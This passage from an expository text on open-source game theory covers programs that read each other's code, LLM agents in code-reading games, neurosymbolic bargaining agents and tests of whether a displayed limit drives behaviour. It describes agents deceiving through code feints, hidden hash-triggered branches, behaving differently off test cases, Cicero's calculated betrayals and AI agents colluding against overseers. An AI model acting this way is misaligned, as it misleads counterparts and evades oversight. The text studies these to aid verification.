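In the earlier examples, a buyer read the seller's program and then chose an offer. If the buyer is also a program, each can read the other's code and base its choices on what it finds. This can make a promise credible even when both sides would otherwise gain by breaking it.

### A program that cooperates with its copies

Suppose a buyer and a seller have agreed on a price for rice, and each must send its half of the deal before seeing the other's. The seller can ship good rice or spoiled rice, and the buyer can send a good cheque or a bad one. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. A player's own payoffs might be:

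| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Two players who can't see each other's plans therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered players who submit programs to act for them, where each program can read the other's text. Both players could submit this one:

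```
if other_program == my_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player switched to any other program, the other player's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning that each program can read the others and no player gains by submitting a different one. The players meet only once, so the cooperation doesn't depend on fear of later retaliation.

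Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome of a game that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to. In the opening rice example, the seller's limit is $1.00 and the buyer's is $2.00, and either side can hold the other to a gain of zero by refusing to trade. Two copies of "trade at $1.10 with a copy of this program, otherwise walk away" form an equilibrium, but so do two copies that trade at $1.90. Reading each other's code therefore lets the traders trust a deal but doesn't determine the price.

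### Why exact copies are too strict

The rule breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change to one program, even an added comment, is enough to end the cooperation. If two companies wrote the same rule independently, their programs would almost certainly differ by at least one character. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved programs would help, but somebody would have to write it in advance, and the program still couldn't judge one that wasn't on the list.

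A program could also run its counterpart to determine what it does. But if both programs do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, so neither ever reaches a decision.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) stopped the regress with a program that cooperates without simulating with some small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. If that probability is one in ten, a chain of such programs simulating each other ends after ten steps on average. According to Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, programs that work by simulation respond identically to any two programs that behave the same, so adding a comment to a program's code makes no difference.

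### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues used mathematical proof instead. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof are sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof about the other, and it is not obvious that either can get started. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. About 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect. In fact, they cooperate, for the following reason:

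1. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Logic allows a sentence to refer to itself in this way.
2. Suppose S has a proof. Anyone could then combine S with the fact that it has a proof, and so prove that both programs cooperate.
3. Both programs would find that second proof, and their code makes them cooperate when they do.
4. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what S states, so steps 2 and 3 have just proved S.
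5. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

This is an application of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. The argument depends only on how the programs respond to proofs, so they can have different source code and even be written in different programming languages.

A real program can't search forever, but Critch and colleagues show that two programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Finding a proof by trying every possible string of characters would take far too long, but checking one is much quicker. Critch and colleagues note that if the right proof came first in the search, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second. A seller's owner could therefore supply the proof along with the program.

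A program's default action matters more than how friendly it looks. Critch and colleagues also studied a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two such programs with long enough searches both defect, because the same circular argument now works for defection, even though this program seems more trusting than one that demands proof of cooperation. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when these two kinds of program meet. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the trusting program cooperates and the other defects.

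FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get 5 by defecting. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. An agent that cooperates unconditionally can therefore be exploited by a counterpart that reads its program, just as a seller who reveals a lowest acceptable price of $1.00 can expect an offer of $1.01.

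### Language models as readers

Most code is not written to be easy to prove things about. In a 2013 tournament, 21 programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma with access to each other's source code. As Glass recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the top three ignored the opponent's code and played at random. The programs that tried to analyse their opponents did worse.

Language models are better at reading unfamiliar code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with a benchmark called SPARC. It consists of 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model reads each program and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then made the task harder by removing comments and class names, and finally by replacing every name in the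 code with a meaningless string:

| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The last three models had instructions to reason step by step, while o4-mini does so by default. Scrambling the names lowered the better models' scores by only a few points, so they were mostly following the logic of the code rather than relying on the names. All the models made significantly more errors on programs that involve chance.

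These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. But an average accuracy of 88% still means about 29 wrong predictions in 239, on programs that weren't written to mislead. A dishonest owner could test many programs on the same model and submit one that it misreads. The question was also narrow, since a program that cooperated for ten rounds and defected in the eleventh would count as cooperative.

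Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. After each match, each side could read the other's last program and write a new one. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped, including through how they presented their code. The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game in which a player loses points when the other takes their coins.

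The agents told to deceive made the most attempts to exploit weaknesses in the opponent's program and were the only ones that regularly used feints, code that seemed designed mainly to mislead. But they did not substantially outperform their opponents. The honest agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. When the researchers simulated populations in which the more successful types spread, the purely self-interested agents took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceivers.

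This is mildly reassuring about deception in code, but GPT-4o decided which programs contained feints, and it could see each agent's private description of its strategy. The opponents saw only the code, so a feint that was obvious to GPT-4o may have been much harder for them to spot.

### Writing a response to the opponent's code

A language model can also read an opponent's code and write a program to suit that opponent. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini do this for two players in turn, revising each program after errors or poor results. The players quickly reached the best joint outcome in three simple coordination games, including one that gives each player 11 if both pick their first option but −30 if one picks the first and the other the second. In a harder game, where two agents must collect food together on a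 grid, results varied widely and got worse in the later stages.

The players in these games had the same interests, so neither had a reason to write misleading code. The method also produces a response to one particular program, so that response may no longer be suitable if the opponent changes its code.

Lin and colleagues chose code because agents can't usefully read each other's neural networks. Rearranging a network's neurons changes its list of weights but not its behaviour, so two lists that look entirely different can describe the same agent. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) extends the theory from code to numerical parameters. Each player chooses a list of numbers, and a fixed formula turns both lists into the probability of each action. Equilibria can then be found with ordinary mathematical tools, but this doesn't explain how one agent could understand another's billions of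 weights.

### Strategies in plain English

Glass argues that if a program asks a language model to summarize its opponent's code and then acts on the summary, the code is no longer needed. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each strategy is a short document in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and can split them equally or keep them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Every strategy plays both roles against every other strategy and itself.

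Each extra unit counts for less than the one before, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. Mirror, which shares only with counterparts that would share with it, scored highest of the nine strategies, at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored 40.4. Two other language models agreed with the original judge on 78 and 79 of the 81 decisions.

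Accurate reading didn't always produce cooperation. The second-placed strategy takes from any strategy that shares with takers, including one that always shares. The third-placed strategy takes from any strategy that would take from one that always shares. Both share with ordinary cooperators, and a judge can read both correctly, but they take from each other.

The rule "share if they would share with me" also leaves the outcome open when two copies meet, because it allows both to share or both to take. The judge chose sharing. Glass attributes this to the judge and not to the strategies, so another judge could in principle decide differently. Every document in the game is also guaranteed to be true, because the judge carries it out, whereas a real agent could publish a cooperative description and act on something else.

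### How much a counterpart has to see

Counterparts will often know something about each other's programs without having the full code. Duclaux and colleagues studied this case with eight programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program was given the probability that its opponent was each of the eight. The researchers varied how informative these probabilities were, from 0 (no information) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity), and how cautious the programs were. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it is at least 80% sure that its opponent is one it would cooperate with.

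Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs required 80% certainty to cooperate, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50% certainty, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the information came from similarities in their code rather than their behaviour. Programs that required complete certainty cooperated only at full transparency. More transparency can also help AI agents collude against the people or systems that oversee them.

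The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs. Some results also rest on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but the change no longer happened at a single threshold.

A more general theorem in the same work covers games where each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. The equilibrium outcomes are then exactly those of the original game, as if nobody had inspected anything. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a counterpart who can only run tests. The program's owner can keep its behaviour the same on the test cases and change it everywhere else. If a buyer tests a seller's program with offers of 80, 90 and 100, the seller can still change how the program responds to 88.

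### What no reader can guarantee

Even with the full code, no method works for every program. Suppose a company sells a checker that reads any seller's program and reports whether it would accept a final offer of 88. A seller's owner could buy a copy and submit this:

```
accept(offer):
    if CHECKER(my_program) == "accepts 88":
        return offer >= 95
    return offer >= 88
```

This program does the opposite of whatever the checker reports about whether it accepts 88, so the checker must either give a wrong answer or never answer.

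Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalizes this. If a yes-or-no question is about what a program does rather than how its text looks, and the answer varies between programs, then no procedure answers it correctly for every program. Lin and colleagues cite the theorem as one of the main practical obstacles to program equilibrium.

The theorem rules out a universal checker, but many individual programs are easy to check. Checking the two bargaining programs in the discussion of programmatic policies took only a few lines of reasoning, because their output depends only on the current offer and the round. With prices from 0 to 200 in steps of 0.01 and four rounds, a buyer could try all 80,004 cases. If the output could also depend on earlier offers, there would be about 160 quadrillion possible sequences of four offers, which is too many to try, so the buyer would need a proof.

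An owner can also make code hard to read on purpose. Scrambled names barely slowed the language models, but stronger methods exist. A hash function turns any text into a number in a way that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A seller's program could contain these lines:

```
if hash(message) == 83920174655201938847:
    return offer >= 60
return offer >= 88
```

A buyer who reads this learns that some message lowers the limit from 88 to 60, but can't work out which one. The owner could give the message to favoured customers. A similar line would let the owner secretly raise the limit during the talks. The buyer can at least see that this branch exists, but an owner could bury one in thousands of lines of pointless arithmetic.

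### Refusing what cannot be checked

A buyer can refuse to deal with programs it can't check, so it doesn't have to understand every program. Its checker needs only two answers, "proved" and "not proved", and the buyer treats "not proved" as a no. The program that contradicts its own checker can't harm this buyer, because no sound checker will prove that it accepts 88. Hiding a branch also doesn't help an owner who has to supply a proof that covers every branch.

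Critch and colleagues note that proof-based programs do not cooperate with an opponent made of "spaghetti code", too tangled to analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated. This gives owners a reason to write readable programs.

The buyer can also restrict the language sellers use to write their programs. Tennenholtz used a language without loops, so every program always finishes. Barasz and colleagues defined a class of programs that base their actions only on what they can prove about their opponents, and wrote software that works out how any two of them will treat each other. Decision trees are another class whose behavior can be worked out in advance, as the proofs about Pong showed.

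A buyer that requires proof of cooperation will turn away some honest sellers. For instance, a seller's program may cooperate only because its own search finds nothing, and proving that a search will fail can take longer than the search itself. A buyer that limits proof length could then reject a seller that would have kept its word. More importantly, nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, so a buyer that requires proof would have to reject any agent whose final decisions come from one.

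Refusing to deal with unreadable agents is also a serious disadvantage if competitors are willing to deal with them. Critch and colleagues left open the question of when a population that includes proof-demanding programs would evolve to reward readable cooperation. The simulations by Duclaux and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. With full transparency, every population they tried ended in full cooperation, and the program that demands proof was part of every fully cooperative equilibrium. But all eight of their programs were short and simple, so demanding proof never meant turning away a useful but complicated partner.

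### Verifying an action or a payoff

Nearly all of these results concern what a program will do, not what the outcome is worth to its owner. The proof-based programs don't refer to payoffs, so a reader can't learn from their code what either owner stands to gain. If the payoff for mutual defection rose from 1 to 4, two FairBots would still cooperate and collect 3 each.

In a sale, a seller's program may not reveal the lowest price its owner would accept. Suppose two sellers submit the same program, which trades at $1.50 with a copy of itself and otherwise walks away. One seller could have accepted $1.00, and the other nothing below $1.45. A buyer can prove that both will deliver at $1.50 but can't tell which would have gone lower. Even a proof that a program's limit is 88 shows only what the program will do, since the owner's own limit may be lower.

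Strategies can also hide broader goals. Glass modelled a population of authors in which some cared only about their own payoff, some only about everyone's combined payoff, and some about both equally. All three groups settled mainly on the same three strategies, because sharing with those who share back serves each goal. Glass concludes that the authors' objectives are "nearly unidentifiable from submissions".

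In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this doesn't matter much, because both players know the payoffs and doubt only whether the other will keep its side of the deal. Fearon's two obstacles to a settlement are distrust of the other side's promises and private information. Programs that read each other can overcome the first, but most of the second remains. In the rice example, the seller's owner could submit a program that never sells below $1.60, and the buyer's owner one that never pays more than $1.40. Each program could read the other perfectly and prove that no deal is possible, although any price between $1.00 and $2.00 would have left both owners better off.

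## Combining neural networks with symbolic rules

In a neurosymbolic agent, a neural network turns language or images into symbols. The agent then uses written rules, a planner or a solver to choose what to do. In some agents, another network turns that choice into words.

A seller's network might translate "I could stretch to 90 if you throw in delivery" as

offer(price = 90, delivery = yes)

and the seller's rules might be:

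```
value = price
if delivery == yes:
    value = value - 5
accept if value >= 88, otherwise refuse
```

The offer is worth 85 to the seller, which is below the limit of 88, so the agent refuses it. A counterpart can read both the limit and the cost of delivery in the rules. But if the network output every price as 7 lower than the buyer wrote, an agent selling without delivery would refuse anything below 95 while its rules still listed a limit of 88. In some designs, the network can also bypass the rules and influence the decision directly.

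### Logical rules for playing games

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, introduced NUDGE, which builds game-playing agents out of logical rules. A NUDGE agent chooses each move in three steps:

1. It takes a list of the objects on the screen and gives each relevant fact a probability, such as 0.3 for "the enemy is close to the agent".
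2. It applies rules that link facts to moves. One rule is to go right if the agent has no key and the key is to its right.
3. It combines the rules, each with its own weight, into a probability for every move.

NUDGE finds its rules with the help of a neural network that already plays well. It starts with simple rules, adds one condition at a time and keeps the rules that agree best with the network's moves. Reinforcement learning then sets the weight of each rule.

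The researchers tested NUDGE on three small games that require this kind of reasoning, and the smallest rule sets had five to eight rules per game. In one game, a fish has to eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. They changed the game so that colour determined which fish were safe to eat, and replaced "is bigger" with "same colour" in the agent's rules. The edited agent scored 3.26 without retraining, while a neural agent scored −0.37 and random play scored −0.64.

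The rules are hard to interpret without their weights. In Loot, a game about matching keys to chests, NUDGE scored 5.66. When the researchers kept the same rules but set every weight to 1, the score fell to 0.51, about the same as random play. The names of the rules can also mislead, because the researchers labelled some moves with a purpose, such as going right "to key", but the rule contains only the conditions for going right.

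These agents received their lists of objects ready-made, as the SCoBots did, so the experiments didn't test whether a network could supply accurate symbols.

### A network that can outvote the rules

Some skills, such as dodging a falling coconut, are hard to write as rules. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore ran a neural network alongside the rules and mixed their choices:

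probability of a move = β × (network's probability) + (1 − β) × (rules' probability)

The weight β runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the situation. In Kangaroo, it shifts control to the network when a monkey or a coconut is close, and to the rules when nothing is nearby. The language model GPT-4o wrote the rules, and training adjusted their weights. On a scale where 100 is a human player's score, the results were:

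| Game | Better of two neural agents | NUDGE | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 98.4 | 112.1 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 61.3 | −3.6 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 28.4 | 1.7 | 48.4 |

The rules contributed to BlendRL's performance. When the researchers removed the enemies and obstacles, one of the neural agents scored nothing, while BlendRL still scored in all three games. But the rules left out an important part of the agent's behaviour. The researchers had deliberately not told GPT-4o that the player can punch monkeys, shoot enemies or jump over barrels, so the network had to learn these skills. Someone who read only the rules for Seaquest might not realize that the agent shoots sharks.

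A bargaining agent with this design could break its own displayed limit. Suppose its rules always refuse 85, but its network would accept 85 with probability 0.9. If the network's weight, β, is 0.6, the agent accepts with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54. To rely on the limit, a counterpart would need proof that β is exactly 0 for final offers. But BlendRL's training penalizes values of β close to 0 or 1 to keep both parts in use. Shindo and colleagues mention an alternative in which β acts as a switch, so that only one part makes each decision. If a readable rule controlled the switch, a counterpart could check that the network never handles final offers.

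### Separating strategy from wording

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, built agents that haggle in English over second-hand goods. They took the goods from Craigslist, a classified-ads website, and collected 6,682 negotiations between people as training data. Each agent has three parts:

- A parser turns the other side's message into a short code, such as propose(price=150).
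- A manager chooses the code for the agent's reply.
- A generator finds a sentence that someone used at a similar point in another negotiation, such as "How about [price]?", and fills in the price.

In this design, the parser follows written rules, and in most versions the manager is a neural network. A counterpart who saw the codes could follow each move but could not see the network's limit. In one version that is easier to read, a simple statistical model chooses the type of move, and written rules handle the price. Under these rules, the agent accepts any offer at least as good as its bottom line, rejects anything worse, and makes counter-offers halfway between the two sides' current proposals.

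The lowest price the seller will accept is 70% of the listing price, which both sides can see. For a television listed at $275, that is $192.50, so a buyer who had read the rules could offer that amount immediately and get it. The counter-offer rule is also easy to exploit. If the seller is asking $275 and the buyer proposes $100, the halfway point is $187.50, which is below the seller's limit. The rules, as He and colleagues describe them, don't stop the agent from proposing it.

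The researchers hired people to negotiate with each agent and rate how human it seemed. An agent's utility was 1 at its own target price, 0 halfway between the two sides' targets, and −1 at the other side's target:

| Negotiator | Human-likeness (1–5) | Deals reached | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 |
| Network that chooses words | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 |
| Network that chooses codes | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 |
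| Codes with written price rules | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Words, trained to maximize utility | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 |
| Codes, trained to maximize utility | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 |

The utility figures almost certainly cover only completed deals, since an agent that usually failed to reach a deal could hardly average 1.00 otherwise. The agents trained to maximize utility did so by refusing to compromise, and most people walked away. If failed negotiations count as −1, as they did during training, the agent with written price rules averages about −0.08, narrowly the best result in the table, and the last agent averages −0.56. Readable price rules therefore didn't put an agent at a disadvantage in this test, although its opponents hadn't read them.

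The parts of the system that handle language are less reliable than the rules. The parser treats any message containing "no" as disagreement, so it would misread "No problem, that works." The code for answering a question is "inform", with no content, so the generator selects the answer from sentences that people wrote about other goods. A seller that follows honest price rules could therefore still make false claims about the television.

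### Utilities over several issues

Programs in automated-negotiation contests, such as the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, usually exchange structured offers and avoid the problem of interpreting language. They typically receive an explicit utility function, a formula that scores every possible deal, and a minimum score below which they should walk away. A seller's function might be

utility = price − 5 × (delivery) − 2 × (days until payment),

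where delivery is 1 if the seller delivers and 0 otherwise, and the minimum is 88. The seller would accept 88 from a buyer who collects the goods and pays immediately. With delivery and payment after 10 days, its lowest price would be 88 + 5 + 20 = 113.

The formula also helps the buyer and seller find better deals. If delivery is worth 12 to the buyer and costs the seller 5, including it creates a joint gain of 7. He et al. tested an agent that had to guess at such differences in a game where two players divide books, hats and balls that each values differently. When the players disagreed, the agent estimated the other player's values and gave up the item that was worth least to itself relative to what it was worth to the other player. Agents that could read each other's utilities wouldn't have to guess, though each would also learn how far it could push the other.

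### Cicero's planned moves

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once, and no promise is binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play it:

1. Cicero predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
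2. A planner chooses Cicero's best response. For each conversation, it also picks a move that would help Cicero and that the other player might plausibly make. Together, these moves are the "intent" of the next message.
3. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes a message to fit the intent.
4. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would weaken Cicero's position.

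Cicero repeats this whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan. In 40 online games, its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, who didn't know they were playing an AI.

The intents made the messages more consistent with the planned moves. Experts judged unfiltered messages in 126 situations and found 93% consistent, compared with 83% for a model without intents and 76% for one that also lacked information about the board. In a separate test, a filter for contradictions caught 65% of the bad messages.

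Consistent messages did not bind Cicero to its word. It chose the move with the highest

estimated value + 0.003 × ln(probability of the move, given the conversation),

where the probability came from a model of how people play. Suppose Cicero had promised a move, and this model gave the promised move a probability of 95% and a betrayal 5%. Keeping the promise would then earn a bonus of 0.003 × ln(0.95/0.05), or about 0.009. Cicero would betray its partner if it estimated the gain at more than that. If the values run from 0 for a total loss to 1 for an outright win, a gain of one percentage point would be enough. A player who had read this formula would have learned more about Cicero's reliability than the messages could show.

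Cicero's opponents saw its messages but not its intents, which would have revealed its planned moves for the current turn, including its attacks. One of the filters blocked messages that would give away too much of this information. The intents were less informative about later turns, because a model that imitated people generated those parts instead of the planner. A promise about next year therefore didn't reflect a plan that Cicero had worked out.

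An intent also describes an agent's planned actions without stating its goal. This matters little in Diplomacy because everyone knows the other players want territory. A seller's agent with the same design might display "about to ask for 95" without showing that it would accept 88. Cicero used a neural network to estimate the value of positions, so its planner contained no short formula for its goals.

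### Right decisions from wrong symbols

The main objection to neurosymbolic systems is that a network can learn the wrong meanings for its symbols and still produce the right decisions. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a network classifies pictures of two bits, each 0 or 1, and a rule computes whether the bits differ. If the network labels every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the rule still gives the right answer every time, so training that checks only the answer can't detect that the labels are swapped.

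Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain how to count these shortcuts. Let g be the true symbols, α a mapping from the true symbols to the ones the network reports, and β the rule. The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data,

minus one for the correct mapping. With two bits, each of the four combinations can map to either of the two combinations that give the same answer. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately, only the double flip remains.

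Shortcuts matter most when someone reuses or checks the symbols. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a rule to stop for pedestrians or red lights. A network that confuses the two still stops correctly. But if engineers put the same network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, it could fail to stop for pedestrians. Similarly, proving that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is active would not prove that it stops for people, because the network may not activate that symbol when it sees one.

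A bargaining agent could do something similar. Suppose a network extracts the offer from the conversation and the limit from the owner's instructions, and a rule accepts if

offer − limit ≥ 0.

If the network adds 7 to both numbers, an offer of 90 and a limit of 88 become 97 and 95. The difference is still 2 and every decision is still correct, but the agent displays the wrong limit. Gaps in the training data can hide similar errors. If every training deal included delivery, a delivery cost of 5 with a limit of 83 would produce the same decisions as a cost of 0 with a limit of 88. The decisions would differ only when a buyer offered to collect the goods.

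*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes confused meanings from a simpler failure, in which a network satisfies a rule trivially. For example, a network can satisfy the rule "when the buyer is in a hurry, ask for 10 more" by never reporting that the buyer is in a hurry.

### How often networks take shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) measured how often networks take shortcuts under three common methods for combining networks and rules, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. One task was to report whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s, and another was to add two handwritten digits. The training data covered every combination. For each method and task, the researchers collected 30 networks that gave nearly perfect answers. All of the networks took shortcuts in the bit task, and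 83% to 100% did in the addition task.

The researchers then restricted the addition data to 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, using pairs that were both even or both odd. They scored the sums and the individual digits by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. These networks already processed each digit separately:

| Method | Sums | Digits | Digits with two cures combined |
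|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 88.0 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 41.5 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 98.6 |

The networks got most of the sums right while misreading almost every digit. The two remedies were to label some of the digits and to reward the network for using all its symbols about equally often, but neither worked reliably alone.

The same problem appeared in real driving scenes, where DeepProbLog had to choose actions using 21 named concepts, such as whether the road was clear. It scored 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts. Training on labelled concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2, so an owner who cared only about performance would have had a reason to leave out the labels.

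### Proposed cures

Reading each input separately removed every shortcut when the training data was complete, but this depends on the rule. In the two-bit task, a single network that reads one bit at a time can still flip both bits without changing the answer. In the three-bit task, flipping all the bits changes the answer, so training would correct the error.

Another approach is to train the network on several tasks that use the same symbols. Suppose the training data contains the pair 4 and 5, with the sum 9, and the pair 3 and 2, with the sum 5. A network that reads these digits as 3, 6, 1 and 4 gets both sums right. Training it on products too, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues suggest, rules out this misreading. They state that only the correct reading then remains, but a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still gets every sum and product right, because order doesn't affect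 either. Also training it to identify whether the first or second digit is larger would rule out the swap. In the 2023 experiments, which used different pairs, learning sums and products together raised the digit scores from about 0 to at least 98 with all three methods.

A few labels can also be enough. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes networks that compare each new input with labelled examples. With one labelled example per concept, the concept score rose from 4% to 96% on the even-and-odd addition task and from 25% to 94% on a logic puzzle. Real scenes are harder. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues list four fixes, including this one, that researchers have tried on the driving task, and none removed all the shortcuts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) calls learning good concepts a "far-from-solved problem".

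A tester without labels can train several networks on the same task and compare their symbols. If the networks make the same correct decisions but disagree about the symbols, at least one has taken a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that none has, since they could all have taken the same shortcut. Proving in advance that a task has no shortcuts would be better, but *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) shows that this problem is coNP-complete. A single example proves that a shortcut exists, but no known method can quickly rule out all shortcuts for every large task.

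A modern language model learns the meanings of "90" and "delivery" in its general training, so it is less likely to confuse them than a network that learns only from decisions. But if its owner then trained the whole agent to increase profit, those meanings could change.

### Checking the symbols and the path

An explicit utility function states an agent's goal more directly than anything else in these designs. The decision tree that played Pong showed which signals the agent used, and Cicero's intents showed what it planned to do next. A utility function shows what the agent is trying to get and how much of one thing it would give up for another. If the agent also has a minimum acceptable score, the function shows the worst deal it would accept.

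This holds only if the rules make the decision and their symbols are accurate. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out that a formal guarantee covers what the user intended only if the specification captures that intention and the model uses its symbols according to their meanings. For example, a proof that an agent accepts every offer with a utility of at least 88 doesn't help a buyer if the network miscalculates the price.

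A buyer can check some symbols directly. If the buyer offers 90 and the agent displays an offer of 97, the buyer can see the shift, which would otherwise hide the agent's true limit. An even better design would let both sides negotiate in ordinary language but submit final offers on a form with separate fields for price, delivery and payment date. The numbers would go straight to the rule, and the limit would be a number in the code. No network could then misread the final offer or override the rule, although the seller's messages could still mislead the buyer about what to offer.

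## Testing whether the displayed goal drives the agent

Each family of designs gives a counterpart something to read, such as a line of code, a named activation or a module. To find out whether the agent acts on it, a tester can change it and watch what the agent does. The same procedure works for any of the designs:

1. Locate the variable that supposedly holds the goal or limit.
2. Predict from it which offers the agent will accept, and check.
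3. Change it, and compare the agent's new behaviour with the prediction.
4. Remove it, and see what survives.
5. Repeat all of this on a version of the agent trained to profit when counterparts misread it.

### A worked example

Suppose a seller's agent displays a minimum price of $1.00 for a kilogram of rice. The tester saves a copy of the agent when it faces a final offer, restores that copy before every trial, and makes offers from $0.90 to $1.10. The agent accepts offers of $1.00 or more and refuses lower ones, which matches the display. This is weak evidence that the displayed minimum drives the agent, because an agent that ignored the display and followed a hidden minimum of $1.00 would do the same.

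The tester then sets the variable to $1.10. If the agent relies on the display alone, the lowest price it accepts should rise by 10 cents. It rises by only 4 cents, to $1.04, so 60% of the expected shift is missing and something else also sets the limit. Perhaps the agent averages the display with another record of the limit:

lowest accepted price = 0.4 × display + 0.6 × hidden record

With the hidden record still at $1.00, this gives $0.44 + $0.60 = $1.04. Another possibility is that the agent never goes more than 4 cents above a typical price it learned in training. The tester can decide between these explanations by setting the display to $1.20. The lowest accepted price should then rise to $1.08 if the agent is averaging, but stay at $1.04 if it is relying on the learned price.

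An owner could exploit the averaging by displaying $1.25 while keeping a hidden record of $1.00. The agent would then accept $1.10 (0.50 + 0.60), and a buyer who trusted the display would overpay by 15 cents.

Setting an agent's displayed limit to zero doesn't remove the limit, and the agent might give the rice away. A better test is to overwrite the display with a figure unrelated to the negotiation. Suppose one owner's limit is $0.80 and another's is $1.20, and the tester sets both agents' displays to $1.00. If nothing else carried the limit, both agents would have the same lowest price. Under the averaging formula, their lowest prices are $0.88 and $1.12, so 24 cents of the original 40-cent gap remains. The tester can look for the hidden record of the limit by holding the display fixed and changing the owner's instructions, the earlier messages and any stored files, one at a time. The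 rest of the agent should keep running, since the critique of pruned circuits showed that deleting everything else can create behaviour the full model never had.

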